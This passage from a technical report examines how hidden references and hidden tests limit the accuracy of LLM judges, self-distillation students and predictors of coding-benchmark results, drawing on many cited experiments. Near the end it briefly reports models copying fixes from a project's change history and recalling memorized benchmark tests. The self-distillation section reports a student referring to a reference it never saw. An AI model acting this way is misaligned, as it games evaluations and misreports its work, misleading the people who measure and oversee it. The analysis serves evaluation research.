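They also compared sources with reference answers on two tasks. In HaluEval QA, each question has one correct answer, and the source is a passage of supporting knowledge. In FRANK, people had checked each sentence of a news summary against the original article, and the reference is another summary written by a person. The balanced accuracies were:

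| What the judge received besides the output | HaluEval QA | FRANK |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| Reference only | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Source only | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| Source and reference | 0.903 | 0.618 |

In the first task, where a correct answer repeats the reference, the reference was very useful, although the comparison was exploratory and somewhat favourable to it. In the second task, the reference was useless alone and harmful when added to the article. The judge flagged 31% of correct sentences as errors when it had only the article, and 70% when it also had the reference. Kumar and colleagues think the judge treated any fact absent from the reference summary as unsupported, although two good summaries of an article can include different facts.

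The FRANK annotators used the article, so the article is the hidden data there and the reference summary is only extra information. Extra information can never raise the lowest reachable error, so the fall from 0.769 to 0.618 must come from poor use of the input. In the framework of Xu and colleagues, extra input cannot hurt either, because every family of predictors must include some that ignore the input. A single prompted judge is not such a family, so extra input can make its predictions worse.

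Even showing the judge the question can make it less accurate. On HaluEval QA, removing the question from the judge's input raised balanced accuracy by 0.145. The judge rejected 54% of correct answers with the question and 20% without it. The researchers suspect that the question led the judge to form its own answer and that it then graded responses against it, much as GPT-4o did with its own wrong references. The two prompts also differed in wording, so other explanations are possible.

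An increase in errors found doesn't prove that the judge used the hidden data either. A judge given the source passages of a different question caught 76% of the marked errors, up from 61% with no source. But it also raised more false alarms, 20.9 per error-free answer instead of 12.4, so it was flagging more overall without having any more relevant information.

### Judges that overrule the reference

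A judge's own knowledge usually agrees with the reference, so it is hard to tell which one determined the verdict. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, made them disagree. They took questions from four factual question sets and replaced the reference with a wrong answer, either a randomly chosen one of the same type or a plausible one written by GPT-5. For each question, they wrote one sentence that gave the true answer and another that gave the replacement. They prompted the judge to mark each sentence against the supplied reference.

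The right verdict depends only on whether the sentence matches the reference, so a judge with the reference has a floor of zero. With the original references, GPT-4o was right 98.5% of the time on SciQ, a set of science questions. With random replacements it was right 49.8% of the time. The two kinds of sentence show how three of the judges behaved on SciQ with random replacements:

| Judge | Rejected the true answer, as instructed | Accepted the answer that matched the reference, as instructed | Overall accuracy |
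|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 14.0% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 23.1% | 47.1% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 98.8% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o accepted 14.5% of the sentences it should have rejected and 14.0% of those it should have accepted, so its verdicts contained almost no information about the correct ones. It behaved as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge, and neither kind of sentence did. Qwen-2.5-72B did worse than chance because it often accepted the true answer even though that answer contradicted the reference.

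Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to a conflict between the reference and the judge's knowledge. In a check that supports this, they replaced the reference with the judge's own answer, and accuracy hardly changed. The judges could therefore follow the procedure when the reference matched their own answer. Wrong but plausible replacements also lowered accuracy less, and GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ with those was 77.1%. A reference that records a reasonable but arbitrary choice would probably lower accuracy less than a random one.

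GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four sets, although the paper describes the problem as common to all 13 judges. Training a model to reason before it answers also seems to help. On SciQ, Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while the version trained to reason fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%. But asking GPT-4o to reason step by step on SciQ increased its loss from 48.7 to 66.2 points, while telling it to rely solely on the reference reduced the loss to 34.1 points. Some current judges may therefore use a reference reliably, but good results with correct references are not enough to show that they do.

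### What a gain from the reference measures

Let A be the avoidable loss of a judge without the reference, and B its avoidable loss with it. Under log loss, the judge's total loss is H(Y|X) + A in the first case and H(Y|X,Z) + B in the second. Subtracting one from the other gives

gain = I(Y;Z|X) + A − B

The gain equals the hidden data's share of the floor only if the judge is equally far from the best possible predictor in both conditions. The earlier examples, with one addition, show how badly the two quantities can differ:

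| Case | I(Y;Z\|X) | A | B | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key to a multiplication, judge that cannot multiply | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Key that records one of two good answers, judge that uses it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The same key, judge that ignores it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The floor can therefore be zero even when the gain is large, and high even when there is no gain. The same subtraction works for the share of wrong predictions, with Bayes errors in place of the entropies. In the SciQ experiment with random replacements, the Bayes error with the reference was zero, so all of GPT-4o's 50.2% error belonged to B.

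In the finance experiment, GPT-4o's written answers suggest that the human references helped mostly by reducing avoidable loss, at least on questions GPT-4o could solve. In the experiment with source documents, the small difference between cheap and expensive judges suggests a larger contribution from I(Y;Z|X). Neither experiment measures log loss, so neither gives a figure in bits.

The error rate of a judge on new cases, when it doesn't see the reference answer, is an upper bound on the Bayes error, as it is for any predictor. This holds however much the reference would help a weaker judge. The error rate is not a lower bound, however. Even if the judge predicts only 60% of the verdicts correctly, the Bayes error could be zero, because a better judge might solve the problems without the reference.

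Showing that a hidden reference raises the lowest reachable error therefore requires evidence about how the reference was produced. For example, the test's designer may have chosen the accepted answer at random, or two qualified people may write different keys from the same question. If their keys always agree and they had no information beyond the question, H(Z|X) is probably small, and hiding either key adds very little to a capable imitator's error.

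## Experiments that train a student on a teacher with hidden context

Researchers also use hidden reference solutions to train models. In on-policy self-distillation, one language model plays two parts. As the teacher it reads a problem together with a reference solution, and as the student it reads only the problem. Training moves the student's word probabilities towards the teacher's. Siyan Zhao and colleagues proposed the method in January 2026, and Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, set out its steps:

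1. The student writes an attempt at the problem, up to 1,024 tokens long. A token is a word or part of a word.
2. The teacher reads the problem, the reference solution and the attempt. At each position in the attempt, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. It writes nothing itself.
3. The student gives its own probabilities at the same positions, from the problem and the attempt alone. The loss is the KL divergence of the student's probabilities from the teacher's, averaged over the positions.
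4. The training procedure adjusts the student to reduce the loss and leaves the teacher fixed.

"On-policy" means that the student trains on text it wrote itself. This method is attractive because it gives feedback at every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole attempt.

In these experiments, a student learns to predict a teacher's next token, Y. The student sees X, the problem plus the attempt so far, while the teacher also sees Z, the reference solution. The mathematics is the same as for predicting a grader because the student has to predict, from X alone, something that depends on both X and Z. A grader that reported its probability of a pass would be a teacher with a vocabulary of two tokens. A high loss doesn't mean that the student's answers are wrong, since the student is predicting the teacher's tokens rather than a verdict.

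### The floor for imitating probabilities

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, derive the lowest loss the student can reach. Fix X. Let t(y) be the probability that the teacher gives to token y when it has a particular reference z, and let s(y) be the student's probability. Let a(y) be the average of t(y) over all the references that might accompany the problem. Then

log₂(t(y)/s(y)) = log₂(t(y)/a(y)) + log₂(a(y)/s(y))

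Now average both sides over tokens, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, and then over references. The left side becomes the expected divergence from the teacher. The average of log₂(t/a) is the average divergence of a from t, which is I(Y;Z|X), just as it was for a clue. The quantity log₂(a/s) does not depend on the reference, so its average is simply D(a‖s). Averaging over X as well gives

expected divergence from the teacher = E[D(a‖s)] + I(Y;Z|X)

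The student can bring D(a‖s) to zero by matching the average teacher, but it cannot reduce I(Y;Z|X), because that would require information about the reference that X does not contain.

Suppose a problem has two equally likely reference solutions, one by algebra and one by geometry. When the teacher sees the algebraic solution, it gives "Let" a probability of 0.9 and "Draw" a probability of 0.1. When it sees the geometric one, it reverses them. Averaged over the two solutions, the teacher gives each word 0.5. A student that also gives each word 0.5 has a divergence of 0.531 bits from the teacher in either case, and no student that can't see the reference can do better on average. A student that gives "Let" 0.7 has an average divergence of 0.657 bits, of which 0.126 are avoidable.

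If the student learned from single words sampled from the teacher and were scored by log loss on each, its floor would rise to H(Y|X), which is 1 bit in this example. Of that, 0.531 bits come from the hidden reference and 0.469 from the teacher's own uncertainty, H(Y|X,Z), which corresponds to grader noise. The KL divergence excludes this uncertainty because the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities rather than on a single draw from them. Likewise, the flaky grader with 5% timeouts has a floor of 0.439 bits for an imitator that learns from single verdicts. If the grader instead reported its pass probability for each submission and suite, and the imitator's loss were its divergence from that probability, the floor would be 0.244 bits.

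The identity holds only for the divergence from teacher to student, D(t‖s). *DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same mutual information term to a method that minimizes D(s‖t). The floor for D(s‖t) is also positive whenever the teacher's probabilities depend on the reference, but it has a different value, which is 0.737 bits in the example.

Feng, Feng and Chen (2026) prove the identity for any hidden context in *PAST* and extend it to students from a limited class of models. The limits of the class affect how closely the student can match the average teacher, which is still the target. They also prove that a teacher can succeed every time and teach the student nothing. For example, if any string of ten identical bits is correct, a student that picks bits at random succeeds once in 512 attempts. A teacher that sees a hidden coin flip can write the same bit ten times and always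 succeed. But the student's own earlier bits are unrelated to the coin, so the average teacher gives each next bit a probability of one half. A student that imitates the average teacher perfectly therefore still succeeds once in 512 attempts.

### Divergence that stops falling

Yang and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads text and images. Under self-distillation, the divergence dropped in the first few steps and then levelled off near its starting value. It fell steadily when the teacher was a separate model with the same input as the student. Validation accuracy under self-distillation peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then declined.

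Over 100 steps, the student also referred more and more often to a reference solution it could not see. In one case, its calculation disagreed with what it claimed was in the reference solution, so it re-examined the calculation. Yang and colleagues call this privileged information leakage.

The identity predicts this plateau, but nobody measured I(Y;Z|X) separately to check that the divergence had leveled off at that value. Yang and colleagues treat the floor as independent of the student's parameters, which is true only for a fixed teacher and a fixed set of attempts. In practice the student writes the attempts, so changing the student changes the distribution of X and can move the floor during training.

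Much of the starting divergence may be unrelated to the reference. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) measured the sources of the divergence for two text-only Qwen3 models. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the content of the reference accounted for 29.6% of the divergence. The rest came from the teacher's prompt, mainly a template that switches on long reasoning. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the reference accounted for 17.3%. The template is the same for every problem, so a student could in principle learn its effect. If the model in Yang and colleagues' experiment was similar, a plateau near the starting value would mean that the student had also failed to learn much that it could have learned.

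The original method caps how much any one token can add to the divergence, but the identity describes the loss without this cap. Hossain and colleagues found that the cap removed at least 94% of the positive contributions to the divergence. They also proved that it can reverse the direct push on a capped token, so that training lowers the student's score for a token the teacher favours. The cap could therefore make a student drift away from its teacher even if the teacher had no hidden context.

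Accuracy does not always decline either. Feng and colleagues ran ordinary self-distillation on Qwen3-1.7B for 100 updates with three random seeds. The students scored 42.8% on three mathematics competitions, compared with 38.6% for the untrained model.

### What the student can memorize

The training set usually pairs each problem with a single reference. Yang and colleagues still treat the reference as random, because the student can't see it or derive it from the problem. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a capable enough student could infer something about the reference.

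A student could memorize which reference belongs to each training problem. The divergence on those problems could then fall to zero, because within the training set the problem determines the reference. I(Y;Z|X) is therefore a lower bound on the divergence for new problems but not for the training problems.

Memorization makes the student worse on new problems. Suppose it has memorized whether each training problem's reference uses algebra or geometry, and on a new problem it guesses one of the two at random with the same confidence. Half the time it matches the teacher exactly, and the other half its divergence is 2.536 bits. The average is 1.268 bits, more than twice the floor of 0.531 bits, and the excess is estimation error.

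Yang and colleagues explain how training could teach a student to rely on a reference it doesn't have. Each update pulls the student towards the teacher with one particular reference. They split this pull into two parts, one towards the teacher averaged over references and one specific to that reference. If the same problem came up with many different references, the specific parts would tend to cancel. With one reference per problem, the specific part is the same every time, so it doesn't cancel. Early in training, the student is far from the average teacher and the useful pull towards it dominates, so accuracy rises. Once the student is close, the specific parts make up most of each update. The student then learns to behave as if it had a reference, even on new problems where none exists.

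This account fits the early peak and the later leakage, but a model normally has to see a pair repeatedly to memorize it. The paper's main runs use a batch size of 256 and a training set of about 123,000 problems, so 100 steps cover at most about a fifth of the set. If the runs that measured leakage used the same settings, the student probably saw most problems no more than once. It could still have learned broader patterns, such as which kinds of problem tend to have algebraic references. But if those patterns also hold for new problems, they are part of what X implies about Z, and a good student should use them.

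### What all references have in common

Leakage can also arise without memorization. A teacher with a solution in its prompt may write "according to the hint" whatever the solution is. The average teacher then uses the phrase too, and so does a student that matches it perfectly. Yang and colleagues mention this kind of copying in an appendix. Copying the phrase reduces D(a‖s), the part of the loss that the student can remove, so it could occur even if I(Y;Z|X) were zero.

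The same may be true of a change in how the student reasons. Robert and Qader describe several studies in which a teacher that has the solution gives less probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe". A student without the solution needs these expressions of doubt to try other approaches. In one of the studies, models trained to reason at length lost up to 17% of their accuracy. If every reference makes the teacher less likely to express doubt, the average teacher is also less likely to express it, and a student that imitates that teacher successfully can do worse as a result.

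The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, confirmed that their teachers gave less probability to such words. They then left those words out of the loss or reduced their weight. The students used them about as often as before, and accuracy did not improve.

The minimum divergence does not limit how accurate the student can be, because the student with the lowest loss is the one that best imitates the average teacher, and that student may or may not solve the most problems.

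### Where the reference gives the teacher an advantage

Hossain and colleagues also measured how much the reference helps the teacher to solve problems. They cut off the student's attempts at various points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and had the untrained model continue them with different information in view. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the correct answer:

| Extra information | Failed attempts, 1.7B | Successful attempts, 1.7B | Failed attempts, 4B | Successful attempts, 4B |
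|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 77% | 99% | 67% | 99% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 98% | 59% | 98% |
| Another problem's solution | 32% | 91% | 37% | 93% |
| None | 37% | 95% | 50% | 97% |

The smaller model rescued 77% of the attempts that had originally failed when it had the reference, and 37% when it didn't. An unrelated solution did not help, so the gain came from the content of the reference. Attempts that had originally succeeded had little room to improve. But about 70% of the attempts used in ordinary self-distillation never reach a correct answer, mostly because they hit the length limit.

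Hossain and colleagues prove the same minimum loss as Yang and colleagues, and add that the average teacher is at least as uncertain, on average, as the teacher with a reference. In the algebra and geometry example, the average teacher has an entropy of 1 bit, while the informed teachers have an entropy of 0.469 bits. A student that learns from cases where the reference matters a lot should therefore become less sure of its next word. In training runs on the 1.7B model, the student's entropy rose to 0.70 with ordinary self-distillation and to 0.49 when it trained mostly on successful attempts.

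The gap between 77% and 37% can partly reflect a lack of skill, so it does not measure the floor. The same is true of a judge's gain from a reference answer. The larger model rescued 50% of its failed attempts without help, which suggests that the smaller model fell short partly because it lacked skill. The only information hidden from a perfect reasoner would be arbitrary, such as which of several valid methods the reference uses.

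Hossain and colleagues used these results to design a variant, OASIS, that trains mainly on attempts with a correct final answer. Its teacher sees another of the student's own attempts, usually an unsuccessful one, in place of a written solution. The gains over the untrained model, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Ordinary self-distillation | OASIS |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 3.05 | 3.64 |
| 4B | 1.98 | 3.84 |
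| 8B | 0.14 | 3.19 |

The results suggest that a student doesn't need the written solution, but the differences are uncertain because most scores come from a single training run and each of the three competitions has only 30 problems. In a second comparison, ordinary self-distillation trained on about four times as many problems as OASIS. It then trailed OASIS by 0.10 points instead of 1.86 for the 4B model, and by 1.03 instead of 3.05 for the 8B model.

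### How much the hidden context adds

An improvement over the untrained model does not show that the reference helped, because distillation can work without one. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects. Their teacher reasoned at length, while the student answered directly during training. This gave the teacher something to pass on even without a reference. They then tested the students with long reasoning switched on. For Qwen3-1.7B, the gains after 100 steps were:

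| What the teacher saw | Average length in tokens | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 0 | 1.80 |
| The answer to a different problem | 13 | 1.67 |
| The correct answer | 13 | 2.41 |
| A polished solution | 526 | 3.10 |
| A full record of the reasoning | 4,916 | 2.38 |

Training with no reference produced more than half of the best gain. In that case I(Y;Z|X) is zero, and the student could in principle learn everything that separated it from the teacher. The polished solution added 1.30 points, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The full record was nine times as long as the polished solution and helped less. This is consistent with the identity, because a more detailed reference can raise I(Y;Z|X) without giving the student anything more to learn.

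The content of the reference had some effect. In two single-run comparisons, replacing the reference with one of the same length for another problem reduced accuracy by about two points. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the full record added two points after 50 steps.

By step 100, all the SmolLM3-3B students in that comparison had fallen below the untrained model, including the one whose teacher had no reference. An early gain followed by a decline is therefore not enough to show that hidden information caused the decline. When the students wrote long chains of reasoning during training instead of short answers, both models showed losses at step 50 rather than gains, on the same problems with the same references.

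### Hidden data that speeds up learning

Learning using privileged information, which Vapnik and Vashist introduced in 2009, uses hidden data differently. As Robert and Qader describe it, the hidden data help the learner identify difficult training examples but play no part in its final decisions. The hidden data reduce the learner's estimation error but do not lower the minimum error it can reach.

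In the running example, a type B submission passes exactly when the suite lacks the empty-list test. Suppose an imitator trains on 50 verdicts, 15 of them for type B. If it has only the verdicts, it must estimate type B's pass rate from those 15 cases, with a typical error of 13 percentage points. If the training records also include the suites, it can learn what makes type B fail and then count how many of the 50 suites lack the test, which reduces the typical error to 7 points. The imitator still has no access to the suite for a new submission, so the floor remains 0.291 bits.

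Copying a better-informed teacher can also work if the student can recover what the teacher knew. Robert and Qader give an example from robotics. One driving agent learned with the exact layout of the scene, and a second agent learned to imitate it using only a camera. The camera image shows most of what matters in the layout, so I(Y;Z|X) is small. They contrast this with a result by Weihs and colleagues, who proved that imitation can produce poor behaviour when the teacher acts on information the student cannot obtain.

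Yang and colleagues' remedy is to stop training the student to copy the teacher. Training instead makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if the final answer was correct and less likely if it was wrong. The teacher's probabilities affect only the size of the change for each token. Averaged over five tests, the untrained model scored 51.5%, ordinary self-distillation 52.5%, reinforcement learning alone 53.9% and the combined method 56.2%. These figures are for a single model, and Yang and colleagues describe their experiments as limited.

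## Learned predictors of hidden software tests

In software projects, the hidden data often exist before any experiment. Developers usually write tests when they fix a bug, and benchmark designers later use those tests to grade coding agents. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of this kind, consists of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how it works. The agent receives the text of an issue and the project's files from before the fix, and its patch must pass two groups of tests. The new tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. The regression tests pass both before and after the fix, and they catch patches that break something else.

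The regression tests are already in the project, and an imitator that can search the project's files can read them, so they belong to X. The hidden data Z is mainly the new tests.

### What the task description implies about the tests

A good reader can predict part of the new tests from the issue. One task concerns `nthroot_mod`, a mathematics library function that solves equations like xⁿ = a mod p. The issue reports that the function misses the solution x = 0 and gives an example, so a reader would expect a test for that. But the developers had fixed three issues at once, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often made the fix described in the issue and then failed the tests for the other two.

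In another task, the goal is to add type hints to the diagrams that a tool draws of Python code. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name, but the name does not appear in the issue. A patch that produces correct diagrams but gives its function a different name fails with an import error.

An imitator gets the function names in such a patch, but not the names the test file imports. Suppose one suite in ten has an unstated requirement of this kind, and patches almost never meet one by chance. If the imitator has learned these rates but can't identify which suites have the requirement, a patch that does everything the issue asks has a pass probability of about 0.9. The best guess would be wrong for 10% of such patches, and the uncertainty per verdict would be 0.469 bits. Reading code better would not reduce either figure.

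A reader can sometimes infer an omitted requirement from the project's files. For example, a function's name may follow a pattern used throughout the project, or a neighbouring function may show how to treat an edge case.

### How often tests require something unstated

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

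| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation, such as a function name | 35.5% |
| Tests check behaviour that the description omits | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

The first two rows cover about 75 tasks, or 15% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher, because nobody audited the other 362 tasks. The 59.4% would be a poor estimate for the whole benchmark, because o3 was more likely to keep failing a task if its test was unfair.

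OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

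"Broken" here covers tests that are too strict, tests so weak that incomplete patches pass, task descriptions that omit a requirement nobody could reasonably infer, and descriptions that are misleading. Weak tests were the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. The other faults accounted for 23.3% and 24.7%, so most of the disagreement between the two reviews was about weak tests.

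Weak tests can also raise the error floor, because an imitator that detects an unhandled edge case, as in the running example, still can't determine whether the suite checks for it.

None of these percentages is a Bayes error, because a bad patch fails whether or not the tests are fair, and some patches meet an unstated requirement by luck. The reviewers could also see the tests, so they could not directly measure how well someone without the tests would have guessed their contents. The closest evidence comes from the AI agents' work on SWE-bench Pro, where they searched each project to distinguish ambiguity that nearby code resolves from requirements that nothing in the project reveals. For tasks with requirements that nothing in the project reveals, H(Z|X) is above zero.

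### A predictor trained on test results

Shum and colleagues trained SWE-RM on about 100,000 attempts by coding agents, each labelled by whether the patch passed the new tests. The model's input X is the whole record of an attempt, including the commands the agent ran and their output. They tested it on attempts by two agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max. Each agent attempted every task in SWE-bench Verified 32 times, for a total of 16,000 attempts per agent.

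More training data improved calibration. Shum and colleagues sorted the scores into ten bands and compared the average score in each band with the share of attempts that passed. The average gap, weighted by the number of attempts in each band, was 0.481 for a model trained on 500 examples, about seven times the gap for a model trained on 100,000. The extra data reduced estimation error, but a well-calibrated model is not necessarily near the lowest error it can reach.

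They also used the scores to pick one attempt from as many as 32. Models trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes made worse choices as the number of attempts grew, because a single wrong patch with a very high score can be picked over a correct one. Choices improved with more training examples up to about 25,000, but improved little more from there to 100,000.

The **AUC**, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well scores separate passes from fails. It is the probability that a randomly chosen passing attempt has a higher score than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Scores unrelated to the verdict give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. In an experiment on the mix of training data, a model trained on two passing attempts for every failing one had an AUC of 0.805 on the Flash agent's attempts and 0.755 on the Max agent's.

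The AUC also has a ceiling, which depends on the hidden data. In the running example, a perfect imitator has an AUC of only 0.95, because some type B submissions pass and others with the same score fail. The weak imitator that can't tell type A from type B has an AUC of 0.81. Both are wrong on 12% of submissions, so accuracy alone wouldn't distinguish them. But an AUC like 0.805 could be close to the ceiling for real patches or far below it.

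Shum and colleagues pool attempts from all 500 tasks, which makes the AUC harder to interpret. Suppose an agent passes half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. An imitator that scored each attempt only by whether its task was easy or hard, ignoring the patch, would have an AUC of 0.85.

### What the flattening curve shows

The small improvement after 25,000 examples limits how much estimation error SWE-RM can still have. If that error falls as 1/√n, four times as many examples halve it, so the error left at 100,000 equals the improvement since 25,000. If it falls as 1/n, the error left is a third of that improvement. If it falls as slowly as n to the power −1/6, the error left is almost four times the improvement, and a flat-looking curve would be much weaker evidence that little error remains. These ratios are only a guide, because the published curve shows the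 share of tasks solved instead of a loss.

A flat curve does not limit the approximation error, no matter how small the estimation error is, so the floor could be just below SWE-RM's loss or as low as zero.

Other results for SWE-RM suggest that its ranking of attempts could still improve:

| Model | AUC, Flash | AUC, Max | Calibration error, Flash | Calibration error, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
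| Two passes for every fail | 0.805 | 0.755 | 0.080 | 0.121 |
| Trained on a single source, SWE-rebench | 0.814 | 0.774 | 0.076 | 0.048 |
| Final model | 0.783 | 0.768 | 0.051 | 0.047 |

The final model was the best calibrated, but the model trained on a single source ranked both agents' attempts better. If all three models scored the same attempts, the final model's AUC was below the highest its input allows.

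The plateau also depends on how much of an attempt the model can read, which more training examples would not change. With a 32,000-token context, SWE-RM could score only 12.5% of attempts, and the attempts it chose solved 67.4% of tasks. With a 256,000-token context, it could score all of them, and the attempts it chose solved 74.4%.

Before training, Shum and colleagues removed the tasks that no attempt had passed, typically because the tests were too strict or the description was too vague. This makes the labels a better guide to code quality, but it also removes many verdicts that depend on unstated details, so the model has less chance to learn how common such verdicts are. SWE-bench Verified still contains tasks with strict tests, and on those the model may be too confident that a good patch will pass.

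### Predictors that can read the tests

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, gave models almost everything that determines the verdict. They took 200 patches that a coding agent had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks, half of which had passed. In the fullest version, the model could read the patch, the reference patch, the new tests and the project's files, but it could not run the project's code. The share of correct predictions was:

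| What the model received | How it worked | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue and both patches | One call | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| The same, plus the files that the patches change | One call | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Tests and all project files | Free reasoning over many steps | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Tests and all project files | Structured reasoning over many steps | 91.5% | 93.0% |

For structured reasoning, the model had to fill in a template that asked for what each patch changed, a trace of the relevant tests through the code and evidence for its conclusion. In one of the paper's examples, a patch to the web framework Django calls a function named `format` to shorten a year to two digits. A model that reasoned freely assumed this was Python's built-in function and concluded that the patch worked. With the template, the model searched the file and found that Django defines its own `format`,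 which crashes when it receives a number.

The last two rows of the table use the same information, so the gains of 6 and 7 points come entirely from reducing avoidable error. Opus 4.5's full rise from 86% to 93% also reflects extra information. That information seems to have helped little without the template, since Opus 4.5 scored 86.0% with only the issue and the patches and 87.0% when it could also read the tests and the rest of the project. The results with the template suggest that the tests contained useful information that the model had failed to use.

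Most of the remaining 7% is probably avoidable too. The code and the tests together almost determine the verdict, so the Bayes error for this input should be close to zero. Ugare and Chandra found that the model sometimes stopped tracing the code too early, or noticed a real difference between the patches and wrongly dismissed it. In other cases it guessed what an outside library did because the library's source code was unavailable. Those errors could reflect missing data, although a model that knew the library well would not need the source. Flaky tests might account for a few more errors.

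### Less error without the hidden tests

Three other studies improved predictions without showing the model the hidden tests. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) did so without any training. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to score pairs of attempts at the same command-line task, one successful and one not. When they used only the model's most likely grade, the successful attempt scored higher 73.1% of the time. When they averaged the 20 possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, the figure rose to 77.5%. Using a single grade discards the information in the other probabilities and often produces ties. Averaging 16 separate evaluations also raised accuracy, from 74.7% to 77.4%. Because both attempts in a pair come from the same task, recognizing easy tasks cannot inflate these figures.

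In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, an agent searches the project and writes a checklist for the task, and a second model scores each patch against it. Neither has access to the new tests or the reference patch. The checklist scores predicted the test results of patches by Qwen3-32B with an AUC of 0.886, which is higher than any figure for SWE-RM. However, Qwen3-32B solves only 22.6% of the tasks on average per attempt, and a weaker agent's failures may be easier to spot.

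The researchers also used the scores to choose one of 16 patches for each task. The chosen patches solved 40.6% of tasks, while choosing with the hidden tests would have solved 51.4%. The gap is an upper limit on what a better reader could gain, because no reader of X alone can be sure of matching a selector that knows the test results. When the agent wrote its checklist from the issue alone, the share of tasks solved fell by 4.0 points. Some of that loss may come from a higher error floor, since the project's files contain interfaces and conventions that the issue leaves out.

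The checklists sometimes rejected patches that passed the hidden tests. GPT-5 judged that 54% of the failed checklist items raised a plausible problem, such as an unhandled edge case. A developer might want to know about those problems, but the rejections still mispredicted the tests' verdict. Predicting it better would have required knowing what the tests don't check.

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a model to write its own tests and run them on a patch. Running code distinguishes this model from the other predictors here, but it still has no access to the hidden tests. During training, the model earned a reward when its tests caught patches that the hidden tests had rejected. The researchers then compared versions of the model on one fixed collection of patches:

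| Version | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| After imitating selected attempts | 73.0% | 72.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 87.4% | 80.0% |

After reinforcement learning, the model rejected more wrong patches and accepted more correct ones. Stricter judging alone would have made it accept fewer correct patches, so training removed avoidable error. The average of its rates of accepting wrong patches and rejecting correct ones fell from 27.5% to 16.3% on the same patches. Before training, the median test it wrote contained no assertions, which are the statements that check a result. After training, the median was 11.

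The gain was smaller on some patches. The trained model rejected 91.0% of artificial faults of familiar kinds but only 74.0% of natural mistakes by other models. Mohsin and colleagues define a correct patch as one that passes the benchmark. Some of the "wrong" patches that their model accepted may therefore work, and have failed only because they lacked a function name that was never stated. The results don't show how many of the remaining errors are of this kind.

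### Models that remember the tests

When a benchmark is public, it is hard to know what was not in a model's training data. OpenAI gives the example of a Django task whose tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`. The issue doesn't explicitly specify it, but GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. Each could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes, sometimes word for word.

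An imitator that has memorized public test suites can have an error rate below the Bayes error for an unfamiliar project. Each public task has one fixed suite, so an imitator that has memorized it can determine Z from the task's name alone. An error rate from a public benchmark is therefore not a safe upper bound on the Bayes error for private code.

Ugare and Chandra acknowledge that their models may have trained on these tasks, but argue that memorization would affect all conditions equally, since their main conclusions compare the same model under different conditions. This is reasonable for the comparison between free and structured reasoning, where the model can read the tests either way. It's less convincing for the comparison between 86% and 87%, because memorizing the tests would help most when the model can't see them.

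Information the coding agent has memorized can also leak into X. If the agent has memorized the parameter `edit_only` and adds it to its patch, an imitator that has never seen the tests can see it there. A very specific, unexplained name suggests that the agent has memorized what the tests require, so the imitator can raise its estimate of the pass probability.

A project's history is another source of leaks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the record of past changes. Ugare and Chandra blocked access to that record, as did the researchers who developed the checklists, but blocking it does not remove what a model learned in training.

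### A comparison that would isolate the floor

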